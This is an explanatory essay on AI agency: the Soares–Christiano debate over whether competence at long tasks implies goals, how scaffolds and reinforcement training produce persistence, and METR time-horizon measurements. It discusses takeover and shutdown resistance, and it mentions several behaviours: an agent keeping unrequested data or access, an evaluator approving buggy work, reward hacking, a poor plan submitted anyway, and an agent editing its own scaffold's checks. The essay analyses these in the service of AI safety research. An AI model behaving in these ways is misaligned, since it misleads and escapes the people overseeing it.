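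### Can people change the target?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath the post that Soares had overstated the link. He considered a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" The system might want X, or it might just be good at working out the consequences of actions. One way to find out is to ask it about Y instead. If it is equally helpful about Y, and its answers don't subtly favour X, it seems to want neither.

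Suppose the company changes its mind on Wednesday and tells the agent to remove the copied records and keep the old database. If the agent undoes the migration as competently as it was carrying it out, then its user can redirect its goal, and the agent is persistent in doing whatever it was last told to do.

Christiano also thought that Soares's argument relied too heavily on his definition of wanting. In 2023, a language model in a scaffold would already suggest ways around obstacles when told to achieve something, so it already wanted things by Soares's definition, and nobody disputed that. Arguments for AI risk also require that people can't control what the system wants or reliably test it. A system that completes a long task wanted the outcome in the behaviourist sense, almost by definition. It doesn't follow that the system will undermine safety tests, and anyone who thinks it does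 is using "want" in two senses.

This seems to be the most important objection, and Soares's later definition doesn't answer it. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the same book's website, describes an AI that wants something as one that steers reliably toward certain outcomes while anticipating obstacles, adapting and staying driven. Including anticipation makes the definition support the shutdown argument better, because an agent that foresees being switched off can act beforehand to prevent it. But the agent might anticipate only obstacles to its current task.

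Christiano also asked for an example of a task that AI could not do until it wanted things, and suspected that Soares would still be making the argument after AI had made research and development ten times faster. The closest thing to an answer is in the book's resources, where Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much tenacity, think that curing cancer is more likely to require it, and are most confident that curing ageing would. Their answer is candid, but a prediction about curing ageing won't settle the question soon.

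Christiano still thought that a system which gets high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it, and that this becomes more likely as systems become more competent. On his account, this doesn't depend on the length of the tasks. A model trained on a great many ten-minute tasks could acquire such a goal before it could manage a week-long task. Every new language model therefore provides some evidence about whether models are acquiring such goals.

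Others accept that AI systems have goals of a sort but deny that they are the sort that matters. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures from the narrow targets of digital systems. The drives hold in every context and come with an impulse toward self-preservation, while the targets depend on context. Boudry says that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. This is true of a chatbot but not of an agent in the middle of a week-long job, which is already acting on a request. *Computers Don't Want*, a 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that a crafty, sentient AI set on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The distinction between drives and narrow targets is useful, but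 whether training can turn one into the other is an empirical question.

### Long projects built from short-sighted steps

A company could also get long tasks done by prompting the model again after every event. One commenter accepted that no planner could write out the whole project in advance, but pointed out that a scaffold can prompt the model with "What would be a good next action?" as often as needed. The model might then care only about giving a good answer each time.

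The same commenter described a way to train such a system for six-month projects. A human looks at one hour of the AI's actions and rates how good they seem for the long-term objective, so the human does the long-term thinking. The AI is never rewarded for how the project turns out. If it comes to want anything, that is more likely to be the reviewer's approval of the last hour than some outcome months away. In the migration, an engineer would approve or reject each hour's work, and the agent would have little to gain from hiding a copy of the records for later.

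Someone objected that a company is a chain of people who each want to satisfy the person above them, so the wanting is still there. The commenter agreed, but replied that none of it has to be long-term wanting, which is the dangerous kind. A more serious problem is that a system that aims at hourly approval may do the project worse than one trained on results, and the engineer may approve a plan that looks good but isn't. How much worse the results are will affect which kind of agent companies build.

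Another commenter asked Soares for falsifiable predictions and offered one, that AIs would do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without general goals that carry over from one situation to another. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore, and an 85% chance that, if so, AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The chance of both is about 60%. The commenter expected most of the agency to come from a scaffold that prompted the model to plan, criticise its work and try again.

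Critics replied that people disagreed about what "tool-like" meant, and one thought that science was many insights away from defining it. The commenter suggested settling a bet by asking researchers how much a system seemed to want things. That would have produced an answer, but one that partly reflected the researchers themselves. The deadline has passed and agents now do much longer tasks than they did in 2023, but completing a long task doesn't show which side was right unless someone also checks for goals that carry over.

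### The model and its scaffold together

The best reply on Soares's behalf is to count the model and its scaffold as one system. Like Carlsmith's automated chief executive, the two together can pursue a goal that neither has alone. The scaffold could repeatedly prompt the model for the next step in the migration, and the combined system would keep returning to the target.

The commenter who set out this reply added that harder problems create pressure to give the combined system more freedom, since it works faster if it can remove obstacles without asking. If people repeat this often enough, they could end up with a dangerously powerful optimiser without ever having trained a network that had goals about the world. (The commenter was trying to state Soares's side fairly, and personally thought there were good ways to avoid this outcome.)

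Defenders of the redirectable picture answered that this wanting is much less worrying because people can read such an agent's goals, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued, and can edit them. But they also said this would no longer be reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of human design. A defender of Soares largely agreed, and proposed asking first whether ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and then whether people can see and control what the system wants. By this point the two sides disagreed more about what the post had claimed than about the agents of 2023.

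### The same fact as good news and bad news

Steven Byrnes, in a later review of the post, stated what is right about it more simply. Someone worried about AI risk is relieved to notice that language models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own. An investor who wants an AI that can found and run companies as well as Jeff Bezos sees the same limitation and wants somebody to fix it. If the investor succeeds, the worried person loses their reason for relief. The company with the database is in the investor's position, because it will pay more for an agent that doesn't give up before the task is done.

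Byrnes nevertheless voted strongly against including the post in a collection of the year's best, because he thought it was unclear about what it was arguing against and ignored the real reasons for hope. He listed three ways danger might not follow.

- **Competing wants.** An AI can want to finish the job and also want to act with integrity, as people can. If the second want is strong enough, the agent leaves the administrator's password alone even if it will miss the deadline.
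- **Wants that don't spread.** Developers might build the want in such a way that it never makes betrayal look attractive in new situations. Hourly review is one attempt at this. Byrnes thought the idea sound in principle but was sceptical about the practicalities.
- **Not building such systems.** People could keep a human in the loop, with an AI that only gives advice, despite the economic pressure to do otherwise.

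All three are possibilities, and Byrnes didn't claim that any would be easy. But they show that someone can accept Soares's whole argument about persistence and still reject the conclusion about shutdown.

### What is true by definition, and what an experiment could show

Anything that reliably completes a task with unforeseen obstacles must keep working back toward the goal. This is close to true by definition (Soares calls it almost tautological), so no experiment is likely to refute it. The claim applies to the model, scaffold and human supervisors together, and only while the task lasts.

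The takeover arguments require the model to have a goal of its own that persists when its instructions change, appears in unrelated jobs, and leads it to work around people as well as technical faults. Training on long tasks might produce such a goal, or it might only produce a model that pursues its current instruction very well. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

Researchers could test this by giving the same model many unrelated jobs, reversing the instruction halfway through each, and checking whether it keeps working towards the original goal. For example, after a company cancels a database migration, the agent might keep a copy of the records that nobody asked for, or hold on to access it no longer needs. If models fully switch to the new instruction even as they learn to complete longer tasks, Christiano's objection holds up. If the same leftover aim appears in databases,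 marketing and laboratory work, and grows with the length of the tasks a model can complete, that would strongly support Soares's view. If it grows instead with the amount of reward training, even among models that do only short tasks, that would favour Christiano's account of where models' wants come from. As with good behaviour in training, finding no leftover aim would be weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested.

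## How much agency comes from the software around a model, and how much from its training?

Soares's point about long tasks applies to a model and its scaffold together, so it doesn't settle which of them keeps the work on target. This matters for the takeover arguments because people can read, edit or delete a scaffold, but if training has made the model persistent, every product that uses the model will have that persistence too.

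### One task through the loop

Many writers call the scaffold a "harness". *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines it as three procedures that run in a cycle. The first, C, builds the text the model sees, cₜ = C(sₜ), from a state sₜ that includes the history, files, plan and remaining budget. The model then samples a response, aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ). The second, U, carries out the response, collects the result and updates the state. The third, T, determines when the cycle stops. On this definition, an agent is one model paired with one scaffold.

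Take the Tuesday crash in the database migration, where some records put the day before the month.

1. The scaffold sends the model the company's instruction, a list of tools and the error message. The model writes a sentence of reasoning and a command that prints the records around the crash.
2. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text. One date is 25/03/2019, so the model writes a command that counts the day-first records from each branch office.
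3. All of them come from one office. The model edits the conversion program to treat that office differently, and runs it again.
4. The program gets further, then crashes on 40 records that list no office. The model tries the customers' phone codes instead.
5. The program finishes. The model reports that it is done, and the scaffold ends the loop.

The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the company's interface is stateless, so the scaffold has to resend the instructions, tool descriptions and all past actions every time. An agent that seems to have a steady purpose is therefore a model rereading a growing document.

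The software can be very simple. SWE-bench (2025), which tests AI on real bug reports from GitHub, uses an agent called mini-SWE-agent. Its main class has fewer than 100 lines of code, and its only tool is a command line. Other agents are much more elaborate. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 coding agents and found that each had between 0 and 37 tools and that, across all of them, there were seven ways of shortening the history. Seven of the 13 mainly use the plain loop above. Most combine several kinds of loop, for example by testing each fix and repairing it, or by searching a tree of alternative fixes.

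### Notes and teams

A model can take in only so much text at once, and by Wednesday the migration's history may exceed that limit. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the older part and carries on from the summary. Another is a reset, in which a fresh copy starts from a hand-off file that records what remains to be done. Wang and colleagues tested how much summaries matter by switching them off in a purpose-built scaffold. Without summaries, one model doing hospital paperwork in a web browser exceeded its limit in 67 of 72 attempts, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%.

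A scaffold can also give the model a folder for notes, but it can't ensure that the model takes useful ones. When Anthropic had its models play Pokémon, Sonnet 3.5 mostly copied down what other characters told it. After 14,000 steps, it had 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillars, and had got no further than the second town. After the same number of steps, the later Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organised files and a list of lessons from its failures.

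Some scaffolds split the work among subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions and history. An engineer at Anthropic built a team of three subagents to write whole applications. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a game-making program into a list of 16 features, the generator wrote the code, and the evaluator clicked through the result as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. A single agent given the same request produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The team's game worked, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

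All three were the same model under different instructions. The evaluator wasn't strict by default. In early runs it found real bugs but then reasoned that the work should be approved anyway, and the engineer had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times.

### From ReAct to coding agents

The plain loop goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method from Yao and colleagues in which a language model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and observes the result. In the spring of 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a similar loop. The user supplied a goal, and the program generated its own subtasks, searched the web and saved notes. It attracted a lot of attention, but users found that it often repeated steps or did needless research, and seldom finished anything substantial.

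One likely reason is that the model was continuing a transcript, and a transcript containing three failed attempts may well continue with a fourth. Later agents had the same trouble. Rombaut cites a study of three coding agents whose failed runs tended to fall into repetitive cycles that didn't adapt to the results.

By late 2024, coding agents had begun to work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that people had checked, using only a command line and a text editor in a loop hardly more sophisticated than AutoGPT's. The models had improved, and they kept improving while the loops stayed the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, reports that scores with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop, rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Opus 4.5. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists more than 80 models in the same loop,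 with scores from 7.8% for Command A to 97% for Claude Opus 5.

Scaffolds improved too, but a better score doesn't always mean more agency. In the same survey, GPT-4o scored 23.2% with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its next step, and 38.8% with Agentless, which leaves it fewer decisions by taking it through a fixed sequence of finding the bug, repairing it and choosing among the repairs.

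As models became more persistent on their own, developers could remove parts of the scaffolds that had kept the models working. Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers, who called this "context anxiety", added context resets. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so they removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, they also stopped dividing the work into stages.

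### Changing one and keeping the other

Three controlled experiments appear to contradict each other on whether the model or its scaffold, the software around it, matters more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of science agents and concluded that the scaffold hardly matters. Wang and colleagues ran every model in every scaffold three times and got a result between these two.

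| Experiment | What it compared | Changing the scaffold | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 closely matched models and 3 scaffolds, from minimal to elaborate, on 100 software bugs | Moves scores by 8.5 to 13 points | Moves scores by 2.5 to 5 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models and 5 existing scaffolds on 107 medical tasks | 12% of the variance, plus 12% that depends on the pairing | 58% of the variance |
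| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 models of unequal strength and 2 similar scaffolds in 8 scientific fields | 1.5% of the explained variance | 41.4%, from differences in reasoning ability |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each team chose to compare, because the software doesn't account for a fixed share of the variation in performance. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across scaffolds and 2 points across matched models. If the two effects add, the scaffolds account for 4² / (4² + 2²) = 80% of the variance. If the models are instead a more varied group with a standard deviation of 12 points, the same scaffolds account for 4² / (4² + 12²) = 10%.

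The answer also depends on which decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes three levels of scaffolding. In the first, the scaffold handles every critical step and the model only fills in templates, so good and bad models get the same score. In the second, the scaffold does the mechanical work and the model decides only whether to retry after a fault. In the third, the model decides everything, including whether to retry, and the differences between models are large.

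Among full agents, changing the scaffold can make anything from no measurable difference to a very large one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that replacing its own simple scaffolds with the commercial products Claude Code and Codex did not significantly change the length of task that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher in the minimal loop (88.6%) than in Claude Code (85.8%). But in *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold made for the field.

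*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that stronger models did not depend less on their scaffolds, contrary to its registered prediction. On the harder of two sets of research questions, changing the scaffold shifted Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. The scaffolds with separate planning used fewer tools but recovered from mistakes more often. Some of the accuracy gap may come from the tools, because the plain-loop scaffold had a different web browser.

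Success rates also miss some of what a scaffold does. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds differed mostly in whether the agent delivered an answer. On questions that the agent answered under every scaffold, scores were usually within 6 points. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the scaffold had almost no average effect on safety test results, although its effect varied from test to test.

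The clearest case of software supplying persistence comes from Wang and colleagues, who removed a tool that kept a written plan in front of the model. On the browser tasks, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B worked for a median of 176.5 turns with the plan and 63 without it, and its success rate dropped from 18% to roughly zero. Another model, Qwen3.6, succeeded as often without the plan as with it. So a to-do list can account for much of an agent's persistence with one model and little with another.

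An agent needs some software loop, because without one the model doesn't receive the results of its actions. But with a working loop, the choice of model can move the score across almost the whole scale, and most of the progress since AutoGPT seems to have come from the models.

### How training rewards not giving up

Much reinforcement learning rewards single answers, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) calls this a degenerate case because the environment never responds. In training on multi-step tasks, the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and the reward usually comes only at the end. The training system *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) adds explanations of recoverable errors, such as badly formed commands, to the transcript so that the model can correct them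 on its next step.

One common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries the migration eight times and succeeds twice, and each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a score of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, before the rescaling that GRPO usually applies. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely, including whatever the model did after the crash. If another attempt stopped at the crash and reported failure, stopping becomes less likely.

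An attempt that succeeds after three crashes gets the same reward as one that goes smoothly, so the method rewards recovery without anyone having to define it. But if all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. *PivotOPD* (2026) points out this problem and adds separate training at the points where the model got stuck, to teach it how to recover.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small model with a version trained by multi-turn reinforcement learning in identical situations. The trained version's next step was no better on average, and it was the better of the two in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before each comparison, the trained version chose better about two-thirds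 of the time. When both continued from the same mistakes, the trained version completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, against 22.9% for the original, and 51.3% of the games, against 38.6%.

The trained model also needed enough moves to outperform the original. With up to 70 moves and eight attempts at each frozen lake, it solved 72.4% of them, compared with 61.6% for the original. With a quarter of the moves, it did slightly worse than the original. Training had made it better at recovering from mistakes but not at avoiding them. Varying the number of allowed moves during training largely fixed this, presumably because a model with few moves can't rely on a second try.

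Zhu and colleagues changed only the model, and the response to errors improved. This is fairly direct evidence that training can increase agency, which includes adjusting to obstacles. It also counts against a claim by Zhang and colleagues, who treat the scaffold as the system's controller and hold that upgrading the model doesn't improve the response to an error. Starace's results suggest that scaffolds also help with recovery. Zhu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model on short tasks, though, so the size of the effect may be quite different in the largest systems.

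Adding a loop to a text predictor lets it try again. Training on multi-step tasks changes how the model tends to use those further attempts, and that change remains when someone replaces the software around it.

### Where is the goal?

Omohundro's chess robot simply has a goal, but in the migration, the goal could be in any of several places. One way to find out where is to change one part of the system and see whether the agent's goal changes.

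If the agent drops the migration as soon as the company tells it to keep the old database, its goal came from the prompt. This gives little support to a takeover argument, because thousands of copies of the model have thousands of unrelated goals, and none has shown any tendency to keep its goal when a new prompt changes it. The remaining danger is that someone asks for something terrible, or that the agent carries out a reasonable request in a disastrous way.

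After a compaction, however, the agent works from its notes. If Wednesday's summary keeps "finish by Friday" but omits "leave the billing records alone", the agent has a new goal that nobody chose. An agent can also stick to a bad plan because it is in its notes. METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. Omohundro expected a machine to guard its goal against careless rewriting, but an agent that summarises its own instructions risks carelessly rewriting its goal each time. Notes let a goal outlast a single conversation, which makes a long-running scheme more feasible, but people can also discover the scheme by reading them.

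A goal in the trained model would fit the classic arguments best. Every copy would have it, a new prompt wouldn't remove it, and nobody could read it in a file. Zhu and colleagues' results don't show such a goal, only that their model learned to persist at whatever task it was given. But the same training could also give a model a fixed goal, such as making the checking program report success. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini found readable prompts and notes reassuring, but reading them wouldn't reveal a goal of this kind.

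Finally, the goal may belong to the system as a whole. In a SWE-bench experiment, mini-SWE-agent switched at random between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 at every turn, and it fixed more bugs than it did with either model alone. The shared transcript kept both models working on the same bug, but only because both had learned to read a half-finished job and continue it. If a dangerous agent were built this way, replacing one of its models might not change its goal, and tests of each model alone might miss the problem.

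Even so, such a system can resist shutdown only if a model writes a command that would do so and the scaffold runs it. Developers can add a check before the command runs, and Anthropic suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. The check is less secure if the agent can edit the software that contains it. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2025, already modifies its own scaffold while it works.

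## How long are the tasks AI agents complete, and what does that measure?

If success at long tasks goes together with wanting something, as Soares argued, then the length of the tasks agents can now complete matters. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates. Transformer's essay *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the chart first introduced many people to the idea that AI would be a big deal.

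### Timing people, then testing agents

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a financial program by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, takes 8 hours.

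METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needed 1 hour and another needed 4, the length would be 2 hours. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current procedure, in which each agent gets six independent runs per task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

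Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time, p is the agent's probability of success, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. More capable agents have a higher α. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, which were roughly five times shorter. That ratio implies a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

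The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

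The horizon seems to reflect agency to some extent. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks of less than a minute test knowledge and do not require agency, whereas METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But an agent that rarely makes mistakes can have the same horizon as one that makes many and recovers from them, so we can't infer an agent's persistence from its horizon.

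### From four minutes to a working week

Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of about 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at around 50 minutes. A later version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The first version of that paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

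The models soon caught up with the tasks. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR added longer ones, for a total of 228, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The new estimates mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Even so, the larger set was nearly saturated by February, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

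In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the roughly five hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, expected the best horizon to exceed 100 hours by December.

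On November 20, 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

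If these press figures are right, the horizon grew about 600-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027.

### How precise are the numbers?

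The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress if task length doubles every four months. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model's limits. Cotra notes that only 19 of METR's tasks were estimated to take humans more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time, and four reliably.

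The human times are uncertain too. METR's original study counted 558 human attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute, of which 286 succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes a task look quicker than it is, since some of the people who failed would presumably have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 5 hours or about 28 hours.

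The trend is much more robust, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. One possible but untested bias is that METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time could then be different.

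Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability. They reanalysed results from 26 models on the 228 tasks, replacing log₂ t in the formula above with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results better on tasks they had held back when fitting it.

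This correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era and hardly changes the estimates for the strongest ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates for those. They also note that the relationship between task length and difficulty may not hold beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks they analysed. If difficulty levels off again beyond that point, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little gain in ability, but if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while the models keep improving.

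### From twelve hours to three months

A plan to take power from humanity would presumably last for months, far longer than any of these tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive material. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is:

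p = 2^(−t/h)

With a horizon of 12 hours, the agent has about a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours is 2^(−t/12), so it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.9 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of only about 10 minutes.

METR's logistic curve looks fairly similar for short tasks but very different for long ones. The right-hand column below uses the same 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6.

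| Human time | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 98% |
| 3.9 hours | 80% | 73% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| One working month (167 hours) | 1 in 15,000 | 9% |
| Three working months (500 hours) | 1 in 3.5 trillion | 4% |

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two approaches on mathematical programming problems. Both approaches ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper also cautions that METR-style horizons summarise success on one benchmark and do not measure a mechanism. So a good fit on tasks of a few hours doesn't establish whether a three-month plan has a small chance of success or practically none.

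Failures may not arrive at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If failures were independent and occurred at the rates in the simpler statistical model, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. Failure therefore seems to depend a lot on whether the task contains something the agent can't do.

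This raises the average success rate on long projects. Suppose the agent has a horizon of 4 hours on half of all projects and 120 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate on 12-hour projects is about 53%, much as before. But on projects that take a working month it is still 19%, because the agent completes many of those for which its horizon is 120 hours.

Error recovery helps more. Suppose a company splits a 500-hour project into 125 four-hour pieces, and its agent completes a piece 79% of the time. If any failure ruins the project, the chance of success is the same 1 in 3.5 trillion. But if a reliable test shows whether each piece works, and the agent gets up to five independent tries at each, it completes all 125 pieces about 95% of the time, even though its horizon is still 12 hours.

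That calculation is too optimistic, since an agent that fails at a piece once will often fail at it again. If 2% of the pieces are beyond the agent and it can't find a way around them, its chance of finishing falls to about 8%. The calculation also depends on the test, and it is harder for a program to judge a research plan than to check whether database records match. A secret plan to gain power would allow fewer second tries, because people who discovered a failed attempt could respond.

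### Is a month-long project one task?

METR intends each task to be a unit of work that nobody can trivially split up. It would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Cotra wonders whether this idea stops working once time horizons reach several weeks.

Cotra suspects that many long projects are bundles of shorter ones, because longer projects tend to be easier to divide. Someone debugging a failing test for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, so splitting the work line by line between people would go badly. A simple browser game that takes one programmer a day is a little easier to divide, although the graphics and the rules affect each other. A month-long project may benefit from a design document and from having different people work on its parts. Projects that take several years of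 work nearly always have milestones and teams. A mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be an exception.

In the extreme version of this idea, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide up the work, other agents would do the pieces, and they would all use written records to coordinate. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that grasp might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work without tiring, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Given exact specifications, agents had already written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

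One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team of humans would take, rather than how long one person would take. On that measure, a project that a hundred people could finish in a week would be rated much easier than an equally large project that extra people couldn't speed up.

If Cotra is right, a project can last for months even though no model has a goal that lasts that long. Each agent would need to stay on target only for its own piece, and the written plan would connect the pieces. The ability to complete long tasks would then be weaker evidence of persistent goals. A one-week horizon would also be less reassurance that a system can't carry out a three-month plan.

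### Work that no program can score

In METR's November update, agents did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, but none of the designs was useful to the staff. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Models did improve at designing evaluations, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

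One likely cause is training. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can quickly check an answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm and people may disagree about it even then.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar weakness by testing models on its own employees' work. An October round of tests covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use several tools, which standard benchmarks seldom require.

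*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task in a November round that included newer models. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have trouble picking out the key findings.

That reliance on first attempts suggests a shortage of agency as well as of judgement. When the database migration crashes, the agent can see that something has gone wrong, and it has been trained to try again. A mediocre research idea produces no error message, so the agent has to notice the problem itself before it can adjust. METR's software tasks test this ability much less because they have clear success criteria. A takeover plan would depend on it at many points, such as judging whether somebody has become suspicious.

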